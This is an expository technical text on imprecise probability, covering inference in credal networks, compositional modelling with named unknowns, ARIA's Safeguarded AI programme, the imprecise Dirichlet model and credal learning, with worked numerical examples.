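NP^PP is a larger class that includes problems combining search with counting. The results for trees and polytrees hold even if no variable has more than three values. If every variable in a polytree has only two values, an older algorithm called 2U answers queries to the strong extension in polynomial time.

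The proof for polytrees encodes in a query the NP-hard problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number has a two-valued variable with a vacuous credal set, whose value determines the number's group. A chain of three-valued variables starts with probability 1/3 on each value. For each number z, a step in the chain multiplies the probability of value 1 or value 2, depending on z's group, by 2^(−z/h), where h is half the total of the list. The probability removed moves to value 3.

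If the groups have sums s and 2h − s, the final probability of "1 or 2" is

(2^(−s/h) + 2^(−(2h − s)/h)) / 3.

This equals 1/3 when both sums are h and is larger otherwise. For the list 1, 2, 3, the lower probability is exactly 1/3, because 1 + 2 = 3. For 1, 1, 4, the best division has sums of 2 and 4, and the lower probability is about 0.342. Anyone who could always answer the query quickly could therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

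The proof covers both extensions because they give the same answer whenever the variables without parents are vacuous, all the others are precise and there are no observations. However the vacuous variables depend on one another, the result is an average over their possible values, and a single combination of values, which both extensions contain, gives the minimum.

### The tree algorithm on a chain

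In a tree, irrelevance makes the calculation easier because it allows more distributions. A strong extension requires choosing one distribution from each local set and using it throughout the query. Under irrelevance, the choice at a node can depend on values elsewhere in the tree, so an algorithm can optimize each node separately. De Cooman and colleagues use this in an algorithm that works from the leaves to the root.

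Suppose the agent has seen only the record, which says "heads", and wants the lower probability that the coin landed heads. The algorithm starts with the lower and upper probabilities of this record for each possible report:

| Report | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Tails | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The next step moves to the witness. For each way the coin can land, the algorithm takes the lower expectation of the "lower" column and the upper expectation of the "upper" column. If the coin landed heads, a report of "heads" has a probability of at least 0.7, so the lower value is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52. The other values follow in the same way:

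| Coin | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Tails | 0.16 | 0.48 |

At the root, the algorithm considers a bet on heads at price μ, which someone cancels unless the record says "heads". The bet gains 1 − μ if the coin landed heads and loses μ if it landed tails. In the worst case, the gain goes ahead with its lower probability, 0.52, and the loss with its upper probability, 0.48. The coin's chance of heads is also at its lowest, 0.4. The lower expectation of the bet is therefore

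0.4 × 0.52 × (1 − μ) − 0.6 × 0.48 × μ = 0.208 − 0.496μ.

The highest price at which this is not negative is 0.208/0.496, or about 0.419, which is the lower probability of heads. The upper probability is 0.504/0.568, or about 0.887.

In a larger tree, a node multiplies the values it receives from its branches and passes on the result. The algorithm searches for μ by trying different values of μ, and each trial takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

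The strong extension gives a narrower interval, 0.479 to 0.872. The calculation under irrelevance assumed that, if the coin landed heads, the clerk writes "heads" with probability 0.7 after a report of "heads" and 0.1 after a report of "tails". If the coin landed tails, it assumed 0.9 and 0.3 instead. The strong extension must use the same pair of probabilities in both cases, and the pair 0.7 and 0.3 gives the lower bound of 0.479.

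The difference can be much larger. De Cooman and colleagues generated random chains of 5 to 100 two-valued variables, with 200 trials for each length, and observed only the last variable. For chains with more than ten variables, the interval for the first variable was about 0.3 wider on average under irrelevance. They suggest using the algorithm to get safe outer bounds for the strong extension when exact calculation is too slow, but an interval 0.3 wider will often be too vague to help.

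They also applied the algorithm to text recognition, using the first two cantos of Dante's *Divine Comedy* with artificial errors. It gave a single letter for 95.17% of 7,743 characters, and 95.43% of those letters were correct. For the remaining 374 characters, it gave about three possible letters on average, which included the correct one 93.58% of the time. A precise model that had to choose one letter was right for only 64.97% of these characters. The imprecise model was therefore good at identifying where a single guess was unreliable.

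### When the two extensions agree

The two extensions agree for questions that follow the arrows. Before any observation, the probability that the record will say "heads" is between 0.304 and 0.696 under both. The lowest value comes from making "heads" as unlikely as possible at every step. The best choice for the clerk doesn't depend on how the coin landed, so the extra freedom under irrelevance makes no difference. In a chain, the two extensions still agree if all the observations come before the variable in question.

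In a hidden Markov model, a chain of unobserved states produces one output per state. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* proves that the two extensions also give the same bounds for the last state when the agent has observed outputs of earlier states, so the tree algorithm gives exact answers to this query for the strong extension too. This common query covers tracking problems, such as estimating where a vehicle is now from past sensor readings.

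The two extensions can still disagree on other questions about such a model. In one example with two states, each with its own output, the agent observes the second state's output and asks for the lower probability of an event about the first state's output. The answer is 4/7 (about 0.57) under the strong extension and 13/28 (about 0.46) under irrelevance, so only the strong extension guarantees that the event is more likely than not.

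### Approximate answers

For harder networks, an outer approximation gives an interval that contains the exact one, and an inner approximation gives an interval inside it. A cautious builder needs the outer interval, because the inner one can miss the worst case. The difference between the two limits how far either can be from the exact interval.

Da Rocha and colleagues improve an outer method for polytrees called A/R, which passes probability intervals between nodes and combines them with interval arithmetic. Their version, A/R+, turns the intervals that reach a node back into credal sets, combines these sets exactly, and then reduces the result to intervals. In tests on a network of three-valued variables whose local sets had two extreme points, the average relative error of an upper probability fell from 0.38 to 0.03. For inner approximations, they search for a combination of extreme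 points that no small change improves. They also use both methods in a branch-and-bound search, which discards groups of combinations that cannot contain the best answer and, given enough time, finds the exact bounds.

Under irrelevance, *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* shows how to split some queries on graphs that aren't trees into smaller problems. Some of these need only one minimisation at a single node, and others need a linear programme, though a much smaller one. The hardness result for polytrees means no such method is likely to be fast for every graph.

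A more recent approach uses belief functions, which give weight to sets of values, as with the unpainted balls in the earlier urn example. In *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025) test this approach on chains, where exact answers are available for comparison. Their basic method takes time proportional to kn³ for a chain of k variables with n values each.

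In one of their examples, an urn holds 100 balls in four colours, each colour has its own coin, and someone draws a ball and tosses the matching coin. The limits on the colours and coins are:

| Colour | Number of balls | Lowest chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 6–33 | 0.8 |
| Green | 10–42 | 0.6 |
| Blue | 15–32 | 0.4 |
| Yellow | 25–58 | 0.2 |

The exact lower probability of heads comes from having as many yellow balls as possible, then as many blue ones as the other limits allow. This gives 58 yellow, 26 blue, 10 green and 6 red balls, and a probability of 0.328. The basic belief-function method gives 0.253. A version that chooses the weights by linear programming gives about 0.286.

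Much of the loss comes from how the method treats weight on a set of colours. If some weight is on "red or green", the coin lands heads with probability at least 0.6 whichever colour it is. The method instead uses 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, as if both coins had to land heads. The rule for combining belief functions treats the two coins as independent sources of evidence, although only one is tossed.

Some choices of weights give unsafe bounds. Sangalli and colleagues describe a case with four values where weights that match all the given intervals give a lower probability of 0.54, which is above the exact value of 0.52. They prove that their standard choice of weights, after widening the intervals where necessary, always gives a safe bound.

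In random tests with two-valued variables, the intervals were 19% wider than the exact ones after one step and about 40% wider far along the chain. With five values per variable, they were about twice as wide. Sangalli and colleagues conclude that the intervals are often too wide to be useful outside specific settings such as two-valued chains. Whether the method works better on more complex graphs, where exact answers take a lot of computation, is still open.

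## Shared and separate unknowns when modules are composed

The builder of a credal network lists the parts and arrows once. People build many other large models more like software, writing small pieces, connecting the output of one to the input of another, and reusing some of them. Two pieces may then depend on the same unknown fact or on different ones. For example, two demand forecasts might both depend on next year's gas price, while two sensors might each have their own unknown error rate. A pair of credal sets doesn't record whether the unknowns are shared or separate.

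Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, write such models as short programs with two kinds of uncertain step. One is a coin toss with a known probability. The other is an unknown choice, which returns yes or no with a probability that could be anything from 0 to 1. They ask whether such programs can follow the same rules of composition as ordinary probabilistic programs.

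### What full compositionality demands

The rules are simple:

- **Swapping:** if neither of two steps uses the other's result, their order doesn't matter.
- **Dropping:** if nothing uses a step's result, deleting the step changes nothing.
- **Branching:** if a program splits into two branches, and a step before the split doesn't affect which branch runs, the step can move to the start of both branches. An identical step at the start of both branches can also move out.

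Ordinary probabilistic programs obey all of these. Swapping works because sums over x and y can be taken in either order, and dropping works because the probabilities of the unused step's outcomes sum to 1.

The rules matter to a builder because a diagram of a large model has no natural order. If no wire connects two boxes, either could come first, and redrawing the diagram with them in the other order should not change the answer. Such diagrams have a definite meaning in systems called Markov categories. In a Markov category, boxes can be connected in sequence or placed side by side, wires can split to copy a value or end to discard it, and boxes on separate wires can slide past each other.

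Lynch (2024), in a short explanation of *Compositional imprecise probability* with the same title, writes that probability alone gives a Markov category, as does possibility alone, where a model only lists which outcomes can happen, but that convex sets of distributions, which combine the two, do not. Lynch attributes this to the lack of a single canonical way to join a credal set for X with one for Y. Several of the joint models described earlier are reasonable candidates, but none meets all the conditions.

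### From one unknown to two

Liell-Cock and Staton show the difficulty with two programs that each toss a fair coin, then return red or green on heads and red or blue on tails. In the shared program, a single unknown choice decides between red and the other colour in both branches, while in the separate program each branch has its own unknown choice.

The rules turn the first program into the second. Below, `toss` is the fair coin, `choose` is an unknown choice, and `u ? red : green` means "red if u is yes, otherwise green".

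1. Start with the shared program:
 `u ← choose; x ← toss; if x then (u ? red : green) else (u ? red : blue)`
2. Swap the first two steps, since neither uses the other's result:
 `x ← toss; u ← choose; if x then (u ? red : green) else (u ? red : blue)`
3. Move the unknown choice into both branches:
 `x ← toss; if x then (u ← choose; u ? red : green) else (u ← choose; u ? red : blue)`
4. Call the variable v in the second branch. Its name has no meaning outside the branch, so this changes nothing:
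 `x ← toss; if x then (u ← choose; u ? red : green) else (v ← choose; v ? red : blue)`
5. Add an unused choice to each branch, which is the dropping rule in reverse:
 `x ← toss; if x then (u ← choose; v ← choose; u ? red : green) else (u ← choose; v ← choose; v ? red : blue)`
6. Both branches now start with the same two steps, so move them out:
 `x ← toss; u ← choose; v ← choose; if x then (u ? red : green) else (v ? red : blue)`
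7. Swap the toss with the choices, which gives the separate program:
 `u ← choose; v ← choose; x ← toss; if x then (u ? red : green) else (v ? red : blue)`

Each step looks harmless, but the two programs have different credal sets. In the shared program, if the choice is certainly yes, the result is red. If it is certainly no, the result is green or blue with probability 1/2 each. The credal set is the line segment between these two distributions. In the separate program, the choices can also disagree, which adds two more extreme points:

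| | Shared program | Separate program |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme points (red, green, blue) | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) |
| Probability of red | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Probability of green | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Probability of blue | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Expected value of "green minus blue" | exactly 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

The last row comes from a bet that wins 1 on green and loses 1 on blue. Let s be the probability of yes in the heads branch and t the probability of yes in the tails branch. Green then has probability (1 − s)/2 and blue (1 − t)/2, so the bet is worth (t − s)/2. With one shared unknown, s and t are equal and the bet is worth 0, but with two separate unknowns it can be worth anything from −0.5 to 0.5. The intervals for the three colours are the same in both programs, so they are not enough to tell the programs apart.

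The problem appears only when the programs combine the two kinds of uncertainty. If we replace every unknown choice with a fair coin, both programs produce red with probability 1/2, and green and blue with probability 1/4 each. If we instead replace the coin with an unknown choice, both programs can produce any of the three colours.

### Which step fails for convex sets

The nested rule, the usual way to run a program whose steps return convex sets, works backwards from the last step. Under this rule, the move into the branches leaves the result unchanged, but the first swap can change it. If the unknown choice comes before the toss, its probability is the same whichever way the coin lands, but if it comes after, the nested rule may use one probability after heads and another after tails. The credal set therefore grows from the line segment to the four-cornered set at step 2, before the program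 contains a second choice.

So convex sets of distributions do not compose commutatively, because the order of two unconnected steps can change the answer. The fair coin and the vacuous bit from earlier are the smallest example.

Replacing the nested rule with the strong product for unconnected steps doesn't help. The strong product of the fair coin and the vacuous bit gives a match probability of 1/2. But a builder could also toss the coin first and add the bit in a later step, where the chaining rule still allows any match probability from 0 to 1. The free product has a similar fault even without unknowns. Two fair coins tossed one after the other match half the time, but their free product allows any probability of a match.

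A language designer could accept the failure. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) describes a recent language, Gürtler and Kaminski's noDice, in which swapping no longer holds. noDice has an unlabelled unknown choice and very good algorithms for answering queries. A designer could instead keep every rule and treat the shared and separate programs as equal. That seems worse, because a builder who knows that both branches depend on one fact could no longer express this.

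### Naming the unknowns

Liell-Cock and Staton's solution is to give each unknown choice a name. Let A be a finite set of names. A setting answers yes or no for each name, so there are 2ⁿ settings for n names. A model of X is then a function

f : settings of A → probability distributions over X.

The shared program has one name, a. Its function sends "yes" to (1, 0, 0) and "no" to (0, 1/2, 1/2). The separate program has two names, a and b, and its function sends the four settings to the four extreme points in the table. Each program's credal set is the convex hull of its function's values.

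Composition happens one setting at a time. If f uses the names in A, and g takes the output of f and uses other names B, the combined model is

h(s, t)(y) = Σ f(s)(x) g(x, t)(y), summed over x,

where s is a setting of A and t a setting of B. Once s and t are fixed, this is ordinary probability, so swapping, dropping and branching all work. The builder forms the convex hull only at the end, when someone asks for bounds.

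Naming the choices also blocks the derivation. After step 3, both branches contain the choice called a. Adding an unused choice called b is still allowed, but the variable u then comes from a and v from b in the first branch, while u comes from b and v from a in the second. The branches no longer begin with identical steps, so those steps cannot be moved out of the branches as step 6 requires.

Naming the unknowns lets a builder express several of the earlier notions of independence in one language. For the two coins X and Y, if Y's unknown has the same name whether X lands heads or tails, the hull is the strong product; if it has a different name in each case, the hull is the irrelevant natural extension. The builder now writes this difference into the model, whereas in the previous sections it depended on which rule the builder applied to the modules.

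A builder who names the unknowns still has to make judgements about the mechanism. If the biases of two coins have separate names, the tosses are still independent once the biases are fixed, so this model would be wrong for two coins glued together. A builder who suspects glue has to include it in the model, for example with a third name whose setting selects between a joint distribution in which the coins always match and one in which they don't.

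### Two theorems about named choices

Liell-Cock and Staton prove that named models never give wider bounds than the nested rule. Composing the named modules and taking the convex hull at the end always gives a credal set that lies inside the one obtained by turning every module into a convex set first and then chaining the sets. This is because a setting fixes one distribution for each step, and the nested rule allows that same distribution to be chosen every time. The nested rule also allows other choices, such as ones that depend on an earlier result.

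Tighter bounds are an improvement only if the names correctly identify which unknowns are shared. The shared program's value of exactly 0 for "green minus blue" is correct if one fact governs both branches, but far too precise if each branch depends on a separate fact.

The second result, the maximality theorem, shows that a named model has to keep enough information to distinguish functions even when they have the same convex hull. If two different named models are treated as equal and remain interchangeable inside larger programs, then some two programs with different credal sets must also be treated as equal.

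For example, suppose one module returns yes when a is yes and another returns yes when a is no. Each has a vacuous credal set, so they look the same in isolation, but they behave differently when each is placed in turn in the tails branch of the shared program. With the first module, red can have any probability from 0 to 1, and "green minus blue" has expected value 0. With the second, exactly one of the two branches gives red whatever the value of a, so red has probability exactly 1/2 and the expected value of "green minus blue" ranges from −0.5 to 0.5.

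The same trick works for any two functions f and g that differ at some setting. A larger program tosses a fair coin, runs the model on heads, and reports the setting on tails. Its credal set determines which distribution belongs to which setting, so the set differs for f and g.

*String Diagrams for Graded Monoidal Theories* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025) gives a variant of this model a graphical form. Its diagrams have ordinary wires for data and extra wires for the names, so a builder can see whether two boxes depend on the same unknown. The paper derives the rules for rewriting these diagrams from separate sets of rules for the names and for the probabilistic part.

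### What the names cost

The builder has to keep settings that a credal set would discard. One of Liell-Cock and Staton's examples is a robot that tries to move forward twice, from a start through a midpoint to a goal. Each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. With one name per move there are four settings, which give only three different distributions:

| Chances of success on the two moves | Ends at goal | Ends at midpoint | Ends at start |
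|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 both times | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 once and 0.9 once, in either order | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 both times | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

If the robot can also slip backwards, there are two names per move and 16 settings, but the credal set for its final position has only six extreme points. Someone who will never connect anything else to those names can discard the other ten settings, but a library author who doesn't know how others will use the module has to keep all 16.

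Exact queries try every setting, so each added name doubles the work. Liell-Cock and Staton measure this on an urn in which one of N colours has a known share and the rest divide the remainder in an unknown way. This needs N − 2 names, so 15 colours require 8,192 settings. If the usual assumptions about hard counting problems hold, no method can avoid such growth in general. Searching for the worst setting by gradient descent is much faster but can stop at a setting that is not the worst. On these urns, their optimiser stayed accurate only up to nine colours.

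Their other fast method carries an interval through the calculation in a single pass. The result always contains the exact interval, but the method can lose the information that the names were meant to record. For a score of 10 for green, −10 for blue and 0 for red, the shared program has an expected value of exactly 0, but the fast method gives −5 to 5. This is because it calculates the probabilities of green and blue separately, and can resolve the shared choice one way for green and the other way for blue.

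The other drawback is that someone has to decide which unknowns are the same. In Liell-Cock and Staton's programming language, Imp, a program's type includes its names. The type is a description that the compiler checks before the program runs. If a builder chains two modules that both use the name "a", the compiler rejects the program. The function `tag` adds a prefix to every name in a module, so the robot's two moves can use the same code and still have separate unknowns.

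This check catches many accidents, but someone still has to decide whether unknowns are shared or separate. It also doesn't apply between branches, where repeating a name is the intended way to share an unknown. Two teams that each name an unknown "demand" could link the two by mistake if their modules end up in different branches. Prefixing every name prevents this, but it also separates unknowns that are the same.

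Separate names are safer when it is unclear whether modules share an unknown. Every setting of a shared name corresponds to a setting of the separate names in which they agree, so separating them never narrows the interval. It can widen it a lot. In the "green minus blue" example, a builder who knows that the unknown is shared gets 0, while one who knows nothing about the link gets −0.5 to 0.5.

### One coin, tossed twice

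Using one module twice is harder than using two modules once, because "the same module" can mean several things. Suppose a module describes a coin with a chance of heads p between 0.4 and 0.6, and a builder wants to toss it twice. The chance that the tosses match is

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.5 + 2(p − 0.5)².

This is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.52 when p is 0.4 or 0.6, so the correct interval is 0.50 to 0.52.

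Imp builds an interval coin from its two end points. An unknown choice selects a coin with bias 0.4 or one with bias 0.6, and the program then tosses the selected coin. This represents a single toss exactly, because every bias in between is a mixture of the two. But if the program makes the choice once and tosses the selected coin twice, the tosses match with probability 0.52 whichever coin it selects. The program therefore returns exactly 0.52, although the module also allows a fair coin, for which the probability is 0.50.

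| Relation between the two tosses | Match | Two heads | Heads, then tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second copies the first result | 1 | 0.4–0.6 | 0 |
| Same bias, anywhere in the interval | 0.50–0.52 | 0.16–0.36 | 0.24–0.25 |
| Same bias, end points only | 0.52 | 0.16–0.36 | 0.24 |
| A separate unknown bias for each toss | 0.48–0.52 | 0.16–0.36 | 0.16–0.36 |

The error in the third row is small but dangerous, since the answer looks exact but excludes the true value. Taking the convex hull afterwards doesn't correct it, because the hull contains only mixtures of two joint distributions that both give 0.52, and every such mixture also gives 0.52. The missing distribution is the product of two fair tosses, which is not a mixture of the other two products. Repetition independence raised the same issue for the two identical urns.

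A builder can get closer to the exact answer by storing more biases. Two names have four settings, which can represent evenly spaced biases from 0.4 to 0.6, and the lowest match probability is then about 0.502. With three names and eight biases, it is about 0.5004. Including a bias of 0.5 would make this query exact, but other queries reach their extremes at other biases, so the builder would need to know the queries in advance to choose which biases to store.

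Giving each toss its own name is safe, but it discards the information that there is only one coin, and this loss grows with the number of tosses. For five heads followed by five tails, a single unknown bias p gives a probability of p⁵(1 − p)⁵, whose largest possible value is about 1.23 times its smallest. With ten separate biases, the largest value is about 58 times the smallest.

Liell-Cock and Staton avoid the worst confusion by forbidding a program to use the same name twice on one path. A repeated name could mean that the second step reuses the first result or that it draws again with the same bias, and the first two rows of the table show how much these readings differ. Their 2024 paper already had this restriction, since each urn of unknown contents could be used only once. The rule is sensible, but it prevents the language from directly expressing "this bias again, with a new toss",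 which is quite a serious gap for a model with many sensors that repeat the same measurement.

### The problem in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, took up this problem as part of a £59 million programme. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), by programme director David Dalrymple, set out the original plan to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within proven limits on the risk of harm. Such a proof is about a mathematical model of the world, which many people and AI systems would have to build together. Dalrymple therefore wanted a modelling language that could hold both ordinary probabilities and unknowns without probabilities "within one monad". A monad is a general rule for chaining steps that have some side effect, such as uncertainty, and it is commutative if independent steps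 can be reordered without changing the result.

Researchers already had monads for convex sets, and infra-Bayesians had independently found much the same structure. Participants at a December 2023 workshop noted that these monads were not commutative, which they called very inconvenient for probabilistic programming. They asked whether variable names could help.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Programme Discussion Report*, records that by the next meeting, in March 2024, the programme's community had found a candidate, a commutative monad that combines the two kinds of uncertainty, and that Staton gave a talk on the subject. The group also discussed adding named unknowns to an existing monad of measures whose total need not be 1, which is useful for calculating posterior probabilities. They had not yet settled how to implement the names, which models should count as equal, or whether any of this would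 help in practice.

Liell-Cock and Staton posted their first paper two months later and published the final version in January 2025. The maximality theorem largely answers the question about equality. Imp, a library of about 1,200 lines that they published in August 2026, gives a working answer to the question about names. It is much less clear whether the approach helps in practice, since the examples in the 2026 paper are a robot with three positions and a few puzzles about urns, doors and children. The paper shows that named unknowns fit into existing software for probabilistic programs, but it doesn't test them on a model that several teams built separately.

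The programme changed direction in the meantime. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so funding a dedicated team to train specialised AI systems no longer seemed worthwhile. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to the mathematical tools and widened their purpose to include verifying software and hardware. The theory groups seem to have fared worse than this suggests. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a mathematician's blog post based on conversations with some of the people involved, reported that all but a few of the category theory teams had been cut off from the main project and could now work on whatever they liked. It did not name imprecise probability among the three parts it listed as continuing, which were software for programming with category theory, a general framework for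 building systems from smaller ones, and example applications.

Imprecise probability is still among the programme's aims. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, still asks for a framework that supports both kinds of uncertainty, and lists moving from probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models as one way to widen what the tools can verify. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Liell-Cock and Staton credit the programme with supporting their 2026 paper, so the work on named choices continued after the plan changed, but as a small library rather than the settled foundation of a shared modelling language.

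## Learning modules separately and making them fit together

A named unknown still needs a range of values, which builders usually get from data. Different teams may collect the data at different times and places, so modules that are each accurate can fail to fit together.

### From counts to a credal set

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model turns counts into a credal set. Suppose a team has n observations of a variable, and nᵢ of them had value i. A Bayesian could start from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior over unknown chances. It acts like s imaginary earlier observations, of which a share tᵢ had value i, so the probability that the next observation has value i is

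(nᵢ + s tᵢ) / (n + s).

Walley fixes s but allows every way of dividing the imaginary observations among the values. Each tᵢ can then be anything from 0 to 1, so the probability of value i lies between

nᵢ / (n + s) and (nᵢ + s) / (n + s).

Walley suggests a value of s between 1 and 2, according to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009). With s = 2, four heads in eight tosses give the familiar interval of 0.4 to 0.6. The same rule gives Quaeghebeur's triangle from the first section after one A, one B and two O. With no observations, the set is vacuous. Each interval has width s/(n + s), so with s = 2 the width falls to 0.1 after 18 observations and 0.02 after 98.

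In a conditional module, each row of the table has its own counts. If a witness correctly reported 45 of 50 heads but four of only five tails, the probability of a correct report is 0.87 to 0.90 in the row for heads and 0.57 to 0.86 in the row for tails.

Fixing s avoids Lassiter's problem that a set with priors of every strength may never learn. But s also sets the speed of learning, so the choice of s can matter a lot for rare events. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) studies failures in which one cause disables several components at once, and concludes that learning with s = 2 is too fast when a count is zero. For example, if each of 98 failures disabled only one component, the model gives a probability of at most 0.02 that the next will disable several.

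A more general version lets an expert give a range for both s and the shares. Suppose s is between 2 and 10, and the expert's share of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. Five heads in ten tosses then give an interval of 0.45 to 0.55, while ten heads in ten give 0.70 to 0.93. The second interval is wider because the data conflict with the expert's opinion, and the extra width seems appropriate.

These intervals bound the probability of the next observation, and a builder shouldn't read them as ranges of plausible biases. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the basic model with s = 2 gives an interval that contains 0.5 only if 49, 50 or 51 tosses came up heads, which happens about 24% of the time. This is because the interval's width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, while the typical error in an observed share shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

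To find candidates for the bias, a team could instead keep every value whose likelihood is at least 15% of the highest. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, this gives 0.40 to 0.60, while Walley's model gives 0.49 to 0.51. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) also uses a likelihood region, to bound a classifier's predictions. If a builder justifies the strong product by treating each module's members as candidates for the correct chances, the wider interval is the one to use.

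### Learning from several sources

More data from one hospital may not help much if another hospital will use the model. In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) start from several training sets, each drawn from a different distribution, and assume that the distribution of new data lies in a credal set built from them. One of their methods fits a distribution to each training set, gives it a weight of 1 − ε, lets the remaining ε go to any distribution, and takes the convex hull of the results. If the fitted chances of an event at two hospitals are 0.4 and 0.6 and ε is 0.1, the module gives a range of 0.36 to 0.64.

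Another method from Caprio and colleagues takes the smallest positive share of each value as its lower probability. It ignores zero shares so that values seen in only one data set still get a positive lower probability. In their example, one data set contains three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the other contains six 5s and two 6s. The lower probabilities of 4, 5 and 6 are 1/3, 1/3 and 1/4. These add up to 11/12, so the probability of a 5 can exceed its lower bound by at most 1/12, which limits it to 5/12. But 5s make up three quarters of the second data set, so the credal set excludes that data set's observed distribution. In this example, the convex hull of the two observed distributions looks much safer because it includes both.

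The theory uses the credal set to give tighter limits on error. Suppose a learner chooses among 1,000 candidate models using 1,000 new examples, and at least one candidate makes no errors. Under the classical bound, the chosen model's error rate is at most (ln 1000 + ln 20)/1000, or about 0.010, with probability 0.95. If the credal set rules out errors by all but ten candidates, ln 10 replaces ln 1000 and the bound is about 0.005.

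That bound holds only for the distribution that produced the new examples. For any other distribution in the set, Caprio and colleagues add the set's diameter to the bound. The diameter is the largest difference between the probabilities that two members assign to the same event. For the coin module it is 0.2, which makes the improvement from 0.010 to 0.005 irrelevant. They don't guarantee that the set contains the true distribution, and leave that for future work.

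*Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) splits the diameter between two modules. One is a list of possible input distributions, such as those of patients at different hospitals. The other is a list of annotators, each with a table of label probabilities for every input. The joint model is the convex hull of all pairings of an input distribution with an annotator.

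Suppose two annotators agree on clear scans, but on unclear ones the first reports disease with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. If 5% of a hospital's scans are unclear, replacing one annotator with the other changes the probability of any event by at most 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. At a hospital where 25% are unclear, the limit is 0.20. A team that tested its annotators at the first hospital would underestimate how much their disagreement matters at the second. Venkatesh and colleagues call this a gating effect, because the inputs determine how much the disagreement affects the overall probabilities.

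*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) stores a separate credal set of labels for each input instead of a list of complete tables. Suppose half the scans are blurred and half are faint. One annotator reports disease on all the blurred scans and none of the faint ones, and the other does the reverse. With complete tables, the share of disease reports is exactly 1/2 whichever annotator's table is used. With separate sets, the share can be anything from 0 to 1, because the labels for blurred and faint scans can be chosen separately. Storing a coin's table row by row widened the joint model earlier for the same reason.

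### What separate records leave out

Suppose one team records 1,000 tosses of coin X, another records 1,000 tosses of coin Y, and nobody notes which tosses happened together. Each team finds 500 heads. The coins may be independent, always match or always differ. All three possibilities predict the same two records, so no amount of such data can favour one over another, and a Bayesian's prior probabilities for them would not change.

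Paired observations provide this information fairly quickly. If 10 of 20 paired tosses match, the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 gives a probability between 0.45 and 0.55 that the next pair will match, while the free product gives 0 to 1. But pairs are not enough for larger models. Ten two-valued parts have 1,024 joint outcomes, and the earlier example with five coins had a link that no group of four coins could reveal. With more than a few parts, the builder has to rely on judgements about the mechanism.

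### Repeated trials that are irrelevant to one another

The imprecise Dirichlet model assumes that all the tosses share one unknown bias. If the builder judges only that earlier tosses are epistemically irrelevant to later ones, then by definition the agent's interval for the next toss stays at 0.4 to 0.6 after any record, including 1,000 heads in a row.

Long-run averages are still predictable. De Cooman and Miranda proved laws of large numbers for this case in 2008, and Cozman (2010), in *Concentration inequalities and laws of large numbers under epistemic and regular irrelevance*, slightly tightened their bounds. Suppose each of n quantities has a range of at most b. Let L be the average of their lower expectations and U the average of their upper expectations. For any ε > 0, the lower probability that the observed average lies between L − ε and U + ε is at least

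1 − 2exp(−2nε²/b²).

With 250 coins and ε = 0.1, the lower probability that the share of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7 is at least 0.986. The bound given earlier for the independent natural extension needed 2,000 coins for this.

For ordinary independent tosses with a known 0.5 chance of heads, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same formula with L = U = 0.5. The imprecise law therefore gives equally fast convergence, but only to an interval, and the average may never settle on one value within it. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.4 for one toss, 0.6 for the next two, 0.4 for the next four, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The share of heads then keeps moving between about 0.47 and 0.53.

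In practice, the builder can use the law to test the module. If 700 of 1,000 tosses land heads, the upper probability of a share that high is at most exp(−20), about two in a billion, so the builder should reject the interval of 0.4 to 0.6. The law doesn't provide a replacement interval. *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) states a more general version in terms of bets. Someone who keeps buying gambles at prices they accept should become increasingly confident that their average gain won't be negative.

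Cozman shows that an even weaker condition is enough, namely that the expected value of each trial, given the earlier ones, stays within the module's limits. If two distributions satisfy this condition, so do their mixtures, which isn't true of factorisation. But the law can fail if the builder tests irrelevance only for records with positive lower probability. In a version of Cozman's example, K is the convex hull of three distributions over a sequence of coins:

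- Every coin lands heads.
- With probability 0.9 every coin lands heads, and with probability 0.1 every coin lands tails.
- The coins are independent, each with a 0.9 chance of heads.

The module for each coin is a probability of heads between 0.9 and 1. The first distribution gives probability zero to any record that contains tails, so the test leaves out all such records, and the coins pass. But under the second distribution there is a 0.1 chance that the share of heads is 0, however many coins there are.

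The precise and imprecise laws also differ for quantities without a fixed range. In ordinary probability, the law holds for independent quantities with the same distribution as long as their mean is finite. With imprecise probabilities, the law can fail even when every quantity has the same credal set and a finite mean. In another of Cozman's examples, the module contains every distribution over the whole numbers with mean 0, so quantity number i can be i or −i with probability 1/(2i) each and 0 otherwise. The average of such a sequence doesn't settle at 0. Cozman proves a law for unbounded quantities by also limiting their variances.

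### Modules that share variables

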